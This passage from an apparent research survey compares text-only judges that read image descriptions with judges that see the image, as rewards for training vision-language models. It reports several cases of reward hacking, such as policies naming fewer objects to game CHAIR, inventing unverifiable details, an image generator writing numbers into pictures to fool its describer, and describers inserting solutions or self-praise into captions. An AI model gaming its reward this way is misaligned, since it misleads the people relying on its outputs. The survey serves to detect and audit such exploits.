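One wrong score has little effect, but training applies the same rule to many thousands of answers, and the policy shifts towards whatever the rule tends to reward. The direction of the shift can be seen in a simple model where each accepted claim adds a point to the reward and each rejected claim subtracts one. For one kind of detail, such as prices, let c be the share of cases that the description covers and e the share of those covered cases where the description is wrong.

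A strict judge accepts a true claim with probability c(1 − e), so stating a true detail raises the reward on average only if

c(1 − e) > 1/2.

A lenient judge accepts a false claim with probability 1 − c(1 − e), so inventing a detail raises the reward on average if

c(1 − e) < 1/2.

With e = 0.05, the threshold for both is a coverage of about 53%. If only 10% of descriptions include the price, the strict judge accepts a correct price 9.5% of the time. The policy then gets more reward by leaving prices out, and its answers drift towards what a caption would contain. The lenient judge accepts an invented price 90.5% of the time, so the policy gets more reward by always giving one, even when it can't read the sign, and it adds details to its answers that can't be checked against a caption.

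Under either rule, training can also reinforce mistakes that the policy shares with the description. Suppose a policy answers "two legs" in six of eight samples for a three-legged bird and "three legs" in the other two, and the description also mentions two legs. The judge scores the six wrong answers higher, so GRPO makes "three legs" even less likely, and training would remove the correct answers that the policy still gave. This is an inference from how GRPO works, since Vo and colleagues tested existing models without training any.

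### Answers that name fewer objects

Researchers have observed policies leaving details out. CHAIR, an established measure of hallucination, compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the image:

CHAIR = (named objects that are not in the image) / (all named objects).

As a reward, CHAIR works like a strict text-only judge of objects. A caption that names only one object gets a perfect score of 0 if that object is correct. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that models exploit such rewards by naming fewer objects.

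They replaced CHAIR with a score based on F1, which combines precision (the share of named objects that are in the image) with recall (the share of the image's objects that the caption names). If an image contains five objects, a caption that names one of them correctly has an F1 of 0.33. A caption that names four of the five and adds a false one has an F1 of 0.8. The first caption has the better CHAIR score, with 0% hallucinated objects compared with 20%. Training with the new score and a penalty for drifting from the original model reduced hallucination by up to 41% on COCO.

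An F1 score for objects doesn't measure whether the rest of a caption is accurate. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the original model's caption for a photo of a skier mentions a snowboarder, spectators and a chairlift that aren't there. The trained model's caption leaves these out but ends with a remark about the "serene and focused atmosphere", which can't be checked against a list of objects.

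Lee measured how much four published models lost when their hallucination was reduced. Other teams had made them from LLaVA-1.5-7B by preference training. One of them, CHAIR-DPO, was trained with a reward based on CHAIR. The share of its object mentions that were false fell from 14.4% to 3.9%, but the share of the photos' objects that it named also fell, from 80.5% to 65.1%. Lee's averages imply that the average caption lost about 0.7 false objects and 0.4 true ones.

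Lee tested how much of the improvement came from naming fewer objects by making the original model stop writing earlier. He raised the score of the end-of-caption token until the model named the same share of objects as CHAIR-DPO. This alone reproduced 77% of the drop in hallucination on one set of 500 photos and 61% on another.

This change would have been hard to detect from caption length, because CHAIR-DPO's captions still averaged 78 words, compared with 90 for the original model. Making CHAIR-DPO and two of the other models write longer captions didn't restore the missing objects, and 94% to 96% of the added object mentions were repeats. But all four models named fewer objects, including those trained with other kinds of feedback, so a text-only object check isn't the only possible cause.

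*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewarding only the precision of a caption's claims with rewarding only recall. On DREAM-1K, a test of video captions, the precision reward gave 43.1% precision and 34.6% recall, while the recall reward gave 36.4% precision and 39.9% recall. The F1 scores, which combine the two measures, were almost equal at 38.4 and 38.1, so the choice of reward mainly changed which kind of error the model made.

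A judge that sees the image can have a similar effect. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that training with its single-score rewards produced shorter captions, and attributes this to the policy avoiding risky claims.

### Answers that add what the judge can't check

Evidence that policies learn to add details the judge can't refute is less direct. *BalCapRL* (2026) trained a captioner with separate rewards for precision, good writing and matching reference captions by GPT-5-mini. Without the precision reward, the model kept its large gain on CapArena, a benchmark of caption quality, but did clearly worse on DCScore, which penalizes claims that can't be verified in the image. This shows what can happen without a penalty for unsupported claims, but not how often a policy would invent details to suit a lenient text-only judge.

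In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that a model could earn just by mentioning the right things. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked answers for keywords from a reference answer. Another also gave points for visual evidence, which it detected by keyword, and penalized hallucination.

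The evidence check increased the share of answers that Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model that saw the images, classified as reward hacking. The increase was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points across all four model sizes. Yao and colleagues explain that a policy can satisfy the keyword check by naming objects without any basis in the image.

On questions about charts, the researchers had a vision-language model check the evidence instead, and the share of reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the two results come from different tasks. The same large model also checked the evidence during training on charts and detected reward hacking, so it may have missed the same exploits in both roles.

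### When the system under training makes the image

An image generator has more freedom to mislead a describer than a policy that answers questions about a photo, because the policy can't change the photo. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts. LLaVA described each generated image, and the reward measured how fully the description matched the prompt.

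When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write an approximation of that number in the picture. In one image that was supposed to show six turtles, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the number, so the generator could get a high reward without drawing the right number of animals. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how often this happened.

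Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such exploitation. For each training method, they took their examples from the last version of the model saved before the images began to deteriorate.

The turtle example shows that reinforcement learning can find a describer's weakness without anyone pointing it out. It doesn't show that a caption-based reward for answers would fail in the same way, because in that setup the description doesn't depend on the policy's answer. The policy can only learn which details describers tend to omit or get wrong.

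*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a newer case from robotics, in which a vision-language model received images directly and judged whether a robot had completed an assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early.

### Checking high-scoring answers against the images

The most reliable check is to have people compare each claim in an answer with the image. High-scoring answers are a good place to start because training makes answers like them more common. If 11.6% of accepted claims are false, as they were for the strict judge with shared mistakes, a random sample of 50 accepted claims has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one false claim. If only 1.3% are false, the chance is 48%, and raising it to 95% would take a sample of about 230.

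The sample should also include some low-scoring answers, because the high-scoring ones contain few of the true claims that the judge rejected. It should draw claims from every part of a long answer. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), a captioner trained with separate rewards for the middle and end of its captions still had hallucination scores of 0.36 and 0.34 in the second and third quarters, compared with 0.24 in the last.

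Yao and colleagues propose a measure that can help to focus an audit. It compares each answer with the one the model gave to the same question before reinforcement learning:

newly rewarded failure rate = P(the new answer is reward hacking | its reward is higher than the old answer's).

If this rate is higher than the share of reward hacking among all new answers, the reward increases are concentrated on bad answers. Yao and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify the answers, but people could classify a smaller sample. Lee's comparison with the original model, stopped early to match the policy's coverage, would also show whether the policy hallucinates less only because it gives fewer details.

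### A second describer and planted errors

A check that takes less work is to have a model from another family describe the same images, then have a person look at the image wherever the two descriptions conflict. This can reveal a misread price, unless both models misread it the same way.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same errors when they choose the better of two texts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

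n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this measure, the three judges provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Using models from different developers didn't help much. On the same dataset, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture make more similar errors, so avoiding a describer built on the same base model as the policy is still sensible.

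To see what this could mean for descriptions, suppose two describers are each wrong on a share p = 0.05 of what they cover. The share on which both are wrong is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.56, the second describer would be wrong on 58% of the details that the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.07, the average that Hossain and colleagues found between leading models and smaller open ones, it would be wrong on 12% of them. A weaker describer could therefore be a more useful check than a second strong one, although its own errors would cause more false alarms. The calculation probably overstates how many errors would go unnoticed, because two describers can be wrong in different ways. If they misread a sign as different prices, their disagreement reveals an error, whereas two judges that are both wrong about a pair of texts must choose the same one.

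A developer can test the judge directly by taking an answer that a person has checked against the image and changing one detail to make it wrong. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* with judges that see the image. In some cases, the judges missed more than half of the altered answers, and they had particular trouble with spatial errors.

Altering an answer tests different things about a text-only judge, depending on which detail is altered. Changing "dog" to "cat" when the description mentions the dog shows whether the judge uses the description at all. Changing the number of crates when the description doesn't give it shows whether the judge accepts false details. Adding a true detail that the description omits shows whether the judge penalises it.

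Ordinary planted errors rarely reveal shared mistakes, because the person who invents an error is unlikely to choose one that the describer also makes. Altered images like those of Vo and colleagues work better because people have checked the correct count and many models tend towards the same wrong one. If the judge gives "two legs" a high score for a three-legged bird, the developer has found a mistake that would have appeared in the training logs as a correct answer.

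## How description-based judges compare with judges that see the image

A text-only judge can make many mistakes and still be the best judge available, because judges that see the image make mistakes too. To compare the two kinds, researchers need to have both score the same answers and check the verdicts against a common standard, such as human preferences. The comparison is most informative when both judges are built from the same models, so that the main difference is whether they see the image or read a description of it.

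### The Cascade test

Li, Lin and colleagues came close to this with Cascade, their pipeline in which one model describes the image and a text reward model then scores the answers. The describer was Llama-3.2-Vision, an open vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, prompted to describe the image "according to the given question". The reward model was Tulu-2.5-RM, with 8 billion parameters. Its published template has fields only for a user's message and a reply, so the description presumably went into the user's message.

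The researchers compared Cascade with Llama-3.2-Vision judging directly from the image, and with merged models that combine the weights of Llama-3.2-Vision and Tulu-2.5-RM. Cascade uses the same two models, but the part that scores answers receives only text instead of the visual features it receives in a merged model.

One test was VL-RewardBench, which has 1,250 pairs of answers. The others, TextVQA and MMMU-Pro, used best-of-N: Llama-3.2-Vision wrote eight answers to each question, and the researchers counted how often the judge's top choice was correct. TextVQA asks for a word or phrase about writing in a photo. MMMU-Pro has harder questions with ten options. Its standard set gives the question as text, and its vision set shows the question inside a screenshot or photo. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes results with a second reward model, Tulu-3-RM.

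| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | VL-RewardBench overall | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro standard | MMMU-Pro vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision with the image | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM, no description | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| Cascade with Tulu-2.5-RM | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
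| Tulu-3-RM, no description | 45.4 | 36.6 | 56.6 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 20.4 |
| Cascade with Tulu-3-RM | 54.1 | 40.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 23.7 |
| Best merged model with Tulu-2.5-RM | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 |

The last row shows the merged model with the highest overall score on VL-RewardBench. Other merging methods scored higher on some of the other tests.

Adding an image description improved both text-only reward models on every test. In Cascade, Llama-3.2-Vision describes the image and a reward model uses the description to score answers. Cascade did slightly better on VL-RewardBench than Llama-3.2-Vision did when judging with the image. But both scored below chance, and the merged model scored about 16 points higher than Cascade with the same reward model. The gap was 24 points on hallucination pairs.

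When Li and colleagues removed the image from that merged model's input, its overall score fell from 59.7% to 44.5%. Cascade scored 43.8%, so on this benchmark it was about as accurate as the merged model without the image.

The comparison slightly favours the merged models, because the researchers used 400 preference pairs from another dataset to help choose the merging settings but did no such tuning for Cascade. Even so, the weakest of their five merging methods scored 52.3% on hallucination pairs with Tulu-2.5-RM. Given the low Cascade scores, letting text reward models overrule GPT-4o, as CAREVL did, also looks risky, though some of those reward models were much larger.

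### How a judge can do worse than chance

A judge that has learned nothing should choose the correct answer in about half of pairs. To do worse, it has to favor some feature that is more common in wrong answers. In a VL-RewardBench question about what is still on a tray, the correct answer mentions two portions of fries and the wrong one mentions "two hot dogs and some fries". Without the image, Tulu-2.5-RM scored the correct answer 0.57 and the wrong one 1.21. On a question about the number of bananas in a picture, Tulu-3-RM scored the exact but wrong "47" above the vaguer but correct "at least 26". The merged models chose correctly in both cases.

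Suppose a judge picks the more specific answer with probability s, and the more specific answer is correct in a share g of the pairs. If its choice doesn't otherwise depend on which answer is correct, then

accuracy = s·g + (1 − s)(1 − g) = 1/2 + (2s − 1)(2g − 1)/2.

A judge with s = 0.9 is 66% accurate when g = 0.7 and 34% accurate when g = 0.3. VL-RewardBench was built by looking for cases that strong models find difficult, which tends to collect pairs in which the more appealing answer is wrong. A judge that scores 44% on it may therefore still match or beat chance on ordinary pairs, but the score does show that the descriptions seldom contained enough to change the reward model's usual preference. The describer was given the question but not the answers, so nothing in particular prompted it to mention that there were no hot dogs.

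The TextVQA results need a different explanation, because its questions were not chosen to mislead judges. The reward models were trained on preferences between chat replies, which often favor the fuller reply, but a TextVQA answer should be a word or phrase. The models may have picked the wordiest of the eight answers, which would explain why Tulu-3-RM scored 27.4%, below the 48.2% from choosing at random. Adding a description of the image reduced that problem but didn't remove it. The same model wrote the descriptions and the answers, so both could contain the same mistakes.

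On MMMU-Pro's vision set, where the question is part of the image, Cascade had the best score with either reward model. Without a description, a text reward model receives the reply but not the question, which the description can supply. The merged models also have access to the question, but they have to extract it from visual features. Cascade led the best merged model by only 0.7 points with Tulu-2.5-RM and 1.9 with Tulu-3-RM. These results come from one describer released in 2024, and a better one would probably help most where the describer has to copy text accurately.

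### Judges that receive the image but barely use it

The merged model lost 15 points on VL-RewardBench without the image, but many judges lose far less. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the image from the input of six vision-language models judging pairs of answers. They used two benchmarks, VL-RewardBench and MLLM-as-a-Judge, after correcting some of the human labels. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 66.5% to 65.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The largest drop was 4 points, and two models did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

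The researchers attribute this to a preference for the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more facts, context, explanations or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer says that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the image doesn't show the name.

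To measure this preference, they had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers without the image and decide which answer was more informative. They then compared the judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people prefer the more informative answer − accuracy when people prefer the less informative one.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the first group and 26.3% on the second, a bias of 59 points. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o still chose the more informative one 74% of the time.

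This preference does little harm to the overall score, because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. A rule that always chose the more informative answer would score 68%, slightly more than the 67.6% scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested with a standard prompt. If people had preferred the more informative answer in only half the pairs, GPT-4o would score about 56%.

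GPT-4o supplied the informativeness labels and was also one of the judges, so its own preferences may have inflated its bias. But the bias was also large for other models, at 41 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Length explains only part of the bias, because GPT-4o's was still 45 points when the researchers kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths. All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may make better use of images.

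A judge without the image is still not a good substitute for one that sees it. The image helped more on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. A reward from such a judge would encourage a policy to add details whether or not they are true. But the results weaken the usual case for image input, because a developer who replaces a text-only judge with one that sees the image may get much the same verdicts.

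### Adding text to a judge that has the image

Zou and colleagues also tested whether text could direct the judge's attention back to the image. In their simplest method, the judge captioned the image and then used both the caption and the image to choose an answer. This changed accuracy by less than 2 points for all eight models on both benchmarks, and it slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on both.

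A second method had the judge answer the question itself and use its answer as a reference. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

When given a caption, the judge tended to accept unsupported details that the caption didn't mention. When it used its own answer as a reference, it tended to reject true details missing from that answer, such as the correct position of a sign. A lenient text-only judge would make the first error and a strict one the second, but this judge made them even though it could have checked the image.

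In BIRCH, the method that worked, the judge corrects each answer against the image, removes what the image doesn't support and merges the results into one reference text. It then compares the original answers with this text. In one example, the judge replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and the other seven models also improved on both benchmarks.

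The corrected text helps because it covers the claims the judge has to check, while a caption written without the answers can't reliably cover them. But the same model writes the corrections and can leave a false claim in place. With BIRCH, GPT-4o was still right on only 45.3% of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Zou and colleagues built BIRCH for judges that see the image, so their results don't show whether a text-only judge could use the corrected text as well.

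### When a description replaces the image in MLLM-as-a-Judge

The *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains human judgments of answers to image questions from 14 datasets. For about a tenth of the material, the researchers withheld the image and gave the judge either a detailed description by GPT-4V or nothing in its place. The table shows how well each judge's scores for single answers correlated with human scores, and how often it chose the same answer as people when comparing two answers, excluding ties.

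| Judge | Correlation, no description | Correlation, description | Pairs, no description | Pairs, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.126 | 0.060 | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 | 73.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 | 64.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 86.8% | 87.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that descriptions greatly improve language models' judgments, but in their own results this is true only of GPT-4V's scores. The correlation fell for all three models that can't process images, and two of them also became worse at choosing between answers. A long description may have given these weaker models more text than they could use.

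The researchers also point out that judges given a description did better on pairs than judges given the image usually do. GPT-4V chose correctly 87.8% of the time with the description and 77.3% with the image. But it reached 86.8% with neither, so the description can't explain the difference. The results with images come from the full benchmark, while the others come from a sample that may have been easier. With neither the image nor the description, GPT-4V also returned verdicts on only 355 of the 425 sampled pairs, and the pairs without verdicts may have been harder than average.

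GPT-4V's scores for single answers give stronger support for using descriptions. Its correlation with a description was 0.435, much closer to the 0.490 it achieved with images on the full benchmark than to the 0.299 it achieved with neither an image nor a description. In 2024, a capable judge could therefore make good use of a detailed description, at least when it was grading one answer and couldn't simply choose the more appealing of two.

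### The same judge with captions and then with images

In a newer experiment, Ahmed and colleagues first used GPT-5.5 with captions to detect when a model answered a question as if a blank or unrelated image were the right one. They then repeated the judging with the images in place of the captions, keeping the same judge, the questions it was asked and the decision rule. The test covered 12,000 responses from four versions of one vision-language model.

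The verdicts matched in 97.9% of cases. Some of those matches would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge flagged 32.2% of responses with captions and 31.6% with images. The two sets of judgments had a kappa of 0.951, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, which is about 57% at those rates. ChatGPT's caption-based scores for LLaVA-Hound agreed much less closely with GPT-4V's.

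Much of the difference comes from the task. The judge's instructions already stated the kind of case, for example that the image was blank. The judge mainly had to decide whether the response acknowledged the problem or, if the image was unrelated, described what it actually showed. The image's type and main subject were usually enough for that. The captions gave little else, because they had at most twelve words and the captioner had instructions not to transcribe text or report findings. A caption such as "a photo of a market stall" would show that the image couldn't support an answer about a chest X-ray, but it wouldn't be enough to check an answer about the price of the apples.

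Agreement was lower where the judge needed more detail from the caption. It was 99.8% for blank images, 98.3% for images from a different field and 95.5% for wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray.

When the two judgments disagreed, the judge was also more likely to flag the response with the captions (162 responses) than with the images (93). This is probably because some responses correctly described the wrong image in more detail than the caption did, and the judge didn't recognise those details as true. The effect on the overall results was small. In the experiment's best-known comparison, between the original model and the fully trained one, flagged responses fell by 39.3 points with captions and 38.8 with images.

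The two versions agreed closely, but both could still be wrong. On the responses that people had labelled, the caption-reading judge's kappa with the human labels was only 0.63 after weighting the sample to match the full set. The judge flagged 96% of the responses that people flagged, but people agreed with only 60% of its flags. In this task, the choice of judge and instructions seems to have caused more error than the captions did.

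GPT-4o-mini agreed with the same human labels at a kappa of 0.47 when it read only the response, and at 0.79 when it had the question, the type of case and the captions as well. The two prompts also asked different things, so the captions account for only part of that gain.

### Judging an agent from its screenshots

Judging whether a software agent has completed a task also often depends on a few facts. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, compared both kinds of judge on agents that operate websites and Android phones. Each judge received the user's instruction, the agent's actions, and either the last screenshot or a description of it.

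The researchers found that open vision-language models wrote poor descriptions of screenshots, so they trained one, Qwen-VL-chat, on 1,263 examples that GPT-4V had written and people had filtered or corrected. The describer also received the output of text-recognition software. The researchers withheld the user's instruction from the describer because the instruction made it describe things that would be relevant to the task but weren't on the screen. This is evidence that a description written with the question in view can mislead a judge.

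| Judge | Websites (WebArena) | Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-chat with the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Description read by Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Description read by GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |

The figures measure agreement with hand-written tests for websites and with human judgments for Android. On each, the best text-only judge did slightly better than GPT-4V with the screenshot. The differences are too small to show that descriptions are better, and the best text-only judge used a different language model each time, but the results do show that little was lost by replacing the screenshot with a description. Screenshots suit this approach because much of what matters on them is text, which recognition software can extract, and the list of actions is already text.

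The gain over Qwen-VL-chat judging alone is much larger, at 6 points on websites and 23 on Android with Mixtral. But the description pipeline also had extra training, text recognition and a second model, so the gain doesn't come only from separating description from judgment.

Accuracy on websites is also a weak measure of a judge's usefulness. The agent completed only about 16% of the tasks in the researchers' own run, so a judge that always reported failure would be right about 84% of the time, more often than any judge in the table, but would never identify a successful attempt. Better evidence is that the agent's success rate rose by up to 29% in relative terms when it used an evaluator's verdicts to decide when to reflect on a failure and try again.

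### What each kind of judge costs

In 2024, Pan and colleagues presented a describer and a language model, both run locally, as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4V. Open judges that accept images have since reduced that advantage.

Zou and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter vision-language judge on one A100 graphics processor. It took 3.87 seconds per pair with a standard prompt and 7.47 seconds with BIRCH, so writing the corrected text added 3.6 seconds. If a general description also took 3.6 seconds to write, and a text-only judge took t seconds per pair, then judging N pairs about one image would take 3.6 + N·t seconds with the text-only judge, since the description is written only once, and 3.87·N seconds with the judge that sees the image.

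The text-only judge is faster from the second pair onwards if t is 2 seconds, but only from the tenth if t is 3.5 seconds. The higher figure may be more realistic for a judge that explains its verdict, because it has to write the explanation with or without the image, so leaving out the image saves only the time needed to process it.

When a reward model outputs only a number, describing the image can easily be the slowest step. Cascade writes a whole description one token at a time before it can score anything, whereas a merged model processes the image, question and answer in a single pass. Cascade was therefore probably slower than the merged models, even though eight answers shared each description, and it was also less accurate on most of the tests.

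A developer can't share BIRCH's corrected text between judgments in this way, because each pair of answers needs its own.

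## Training describers so that a text-only reader can use the result

Cascade used a general vision-language model as its describer, without training it to write for a text-only judge. Developers can train a describer for a task like this by rewarding descriptions that let a text-only model answer questions about the image. The text-only model, called the reader here, is usually frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training.

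### The reader's accuracy as a reward

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, reward a caption c with the reader's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the image:

R(c) = (1/N) · Σ 1[the reader answers qₖ correctly from c]

The sum is over N questions, q₁ to q_N, drawn at random from those written for the image, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The describer never receives the questions, so it has to write a caption that would help answer any of them.

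Suppose the photo of the market stall has three questions, on the number of crates, the price and the animal, each with four options. A reader that has to guess is right a quarter of the time, so the caption "A fruit stall at an outdoor market" scores 0.25 on average. A caption that also mentions the dog scores 0.5, and one that mentions the dog and the price scores 0.75.

In one training step, the describer writes several captions of the photo, and the reader answers the questions from each. If four captions score 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, GRPO subtracts their mean, 0.5, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.18, which gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the caption with the price more likely and the vaguest one less likely.

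### What CapRL achieved

Xing and colleagues used a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to write five questions for each image. They kept the questions that the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually answered correctly with the image but not without it, which left about 75,000 images. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the describer, with the text-only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the reader.

A fine-tuned version of the same reader used the captions to answer questions from 11 existing benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 39.9% with captions by the untrained describer and 48.3% with captions by the trained one, the same as with captions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Training the describer raised accuracy by 24.6 points on questions about infographics and 8.6 on MMStar, a general benchmark, but only 0.8 on the maths benchmark MathVision.

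Since the two readers were closely related, the describer may have learned to write in a way that suits that model. Another experiment avoids this problem by using the captions to train new vision-language models. When Xing and colleagues replaced the captions in the DenseFusion-1M dataset with their own, the new model's average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 57.1 to 59.9.

Training needs few questions per image. With 20,000 images and one question per image, the average on five benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions per image raised it only to 48.5. One is probably enough because the describer can't predict which detail the question will be about.

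Xing and colleagues also tried replacing the reader with vision-language judges that rated the captions directly. One judge gave higher scores to short captions, and the describer ended up writing only ":description". The other gave higher scores to long captions, and the describer filled them with irrelevant text, including claims that they were high quality. The researchers conclude that such rewards are "fundamentally unreliable", but both judges had only 3 billion parameters. In *VCap* and *ClaimDiff-RL*, training with stronger judges that had reference captions produced better describers.

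### More details and more errors

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and tested the captions in more ways. The table compares the describers before and after training. The image describer started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the video describer from Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT (images) | Coverage | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| HAT (images) | Factuality | 79.3 | 80.5 |
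| Dream-1K (video) | Recall | 33.4 | 45.4 |
| Dream-1K (video) | Precision | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions (video) | Recall | 23.9 | 40.6 |
| CaReBench, actions (video) | Precision | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects (video) | Recall | 29.9 | 54.8 |
| CaReBench, objects (video) | Precision | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The image captions covered much more but were hardly more accurate. The video captions also covered more, but the reference captions didn't support as large a share of their claims. If the number of supported claims about objects grew in line with recall, the number of unsupported claims roughly tripled. Yang and colleagues explain that some of the unsupported claims are true details missing from the references and others are errors.

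The reward does little to prevent such errors. A false detail isn't penalized if no question depends on it, and guessing can raise the expected reward even when one does. Suppose the price sign is hard to read and the describer assigns a 40% probability to 3.50. If the caption gives that price, the reader will be right 40% of the time, compared with 25% if it guesses among four options. Writing that the sign "may read 3.50" would probably earn the same reward, so training doesn't encourage the describer to express doubt.

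Even if the reader could reply that the caption lacks the answer, as in CaptionQA, a guess with a 40% chance of being right would still score higher on average, because that reply earns only 0.30 points.

The reward also encourages length, because a longer caption has more chances to contain an answer. Without a limit, more than 30% of the video captions ran past the maximum length during training. Yang and colleagues added a reward term that starts to fall when a caption exceeds 2,048 tokens and reaches zero at 3,072. Captions can still be very long, and the added term doesn't discourage short false claims.

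### Details that the questions miss

A describer learns to include the kinds of detail that the questions ask about. When Yang and colleagues trained one only on questions about still images, its captions became slightly more useful for finding when events happen in a video. The reader's score rose from 7.4 to 8.9 on one timing test and from 8.9 to 10.3 on another. Further training on videos, with questions such as "At what timestamp does the man first open the blue door?", raised the scores to 14.2 and 15.6. Some of this gain may have come from the switch to video or from a reward for well-formed timestamps added at this stage, rather than from the questions.

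CapRL's filter also keeps only the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B can usually answer from the image, and the describer starts from the same model. Training can therefore teach the describer to mention a price it can already read, but gives it little practice reading smaller print.

Training on one kind of question can also help with others, though. A describer trained only on documents, charts and infographics wrote captions that helped with general questions about images.

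### RACRO and captions that contain the solution

*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a describer to tailor its descriptions to a particular question. The method is called RAPID, though an earlier version of the paper used the name RACRO. The describer receives an image and a reasoning question, is told not to answer the question, and writes four captions. A text-only reasoning model, R1-Distilled-7B, then tries to answer the question from each caption. A caption scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

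The describer can exploit this reward by solving the problem itself and writing the solution in place of the caption, so the reader only has to copy the answer. During training, the share of outputs with a real caption fell rapidly. Gou and colleagues therefore subtract 0.1 from the reward when the reader is right but the output contains no caption. The describer model itself checks whether there is a caption.

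The penalty for giving a solution without a caption is small. Such an output still scores 0.9 if it leads to the right answer, whereas an honest caption that leads to a wrong answer scores 0. An output with both a caption and a solution avoids the penalty. Still, the share of outputs with a caption stayed above 95% for the first 150 training steps.

The researchers also checked 400 outputs by hand and found 19 that weren't valid captions. The automatic check had missed five of them, including one that was introduced as a description but contained a calculation of a circle's circumference. Five cases may be too few to affect the reader's accuracy, as Gou and colleagues argue, but such an output would give a text-only judge the describer's answer and no evidence from the image.

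The paper reports that a stricter check, which penalised any solution in the caption, made the results worse. This finding is unreliable because the scores listed for that version are identical to those for two unrelated experiments on all seven benchmarks.

The table shows how much each part of the method added. The complete system uses a stronger reader, Qwen3-8B, and gives it both the caption and a tentative solution from the vision-language model.

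| Version | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 42.0 |
| With Qwen3-8B as the reader | 47.5 |
| And training on tentative solutions | 50.5 |
| And training on captions, without the penalty | 52.2 |
| And the penalty | 53.2 |

Rewarding captions therefore accounts for 2.7 of the 11.2 points gained. Most of the rest comes from having a stronger model do the reasoning.

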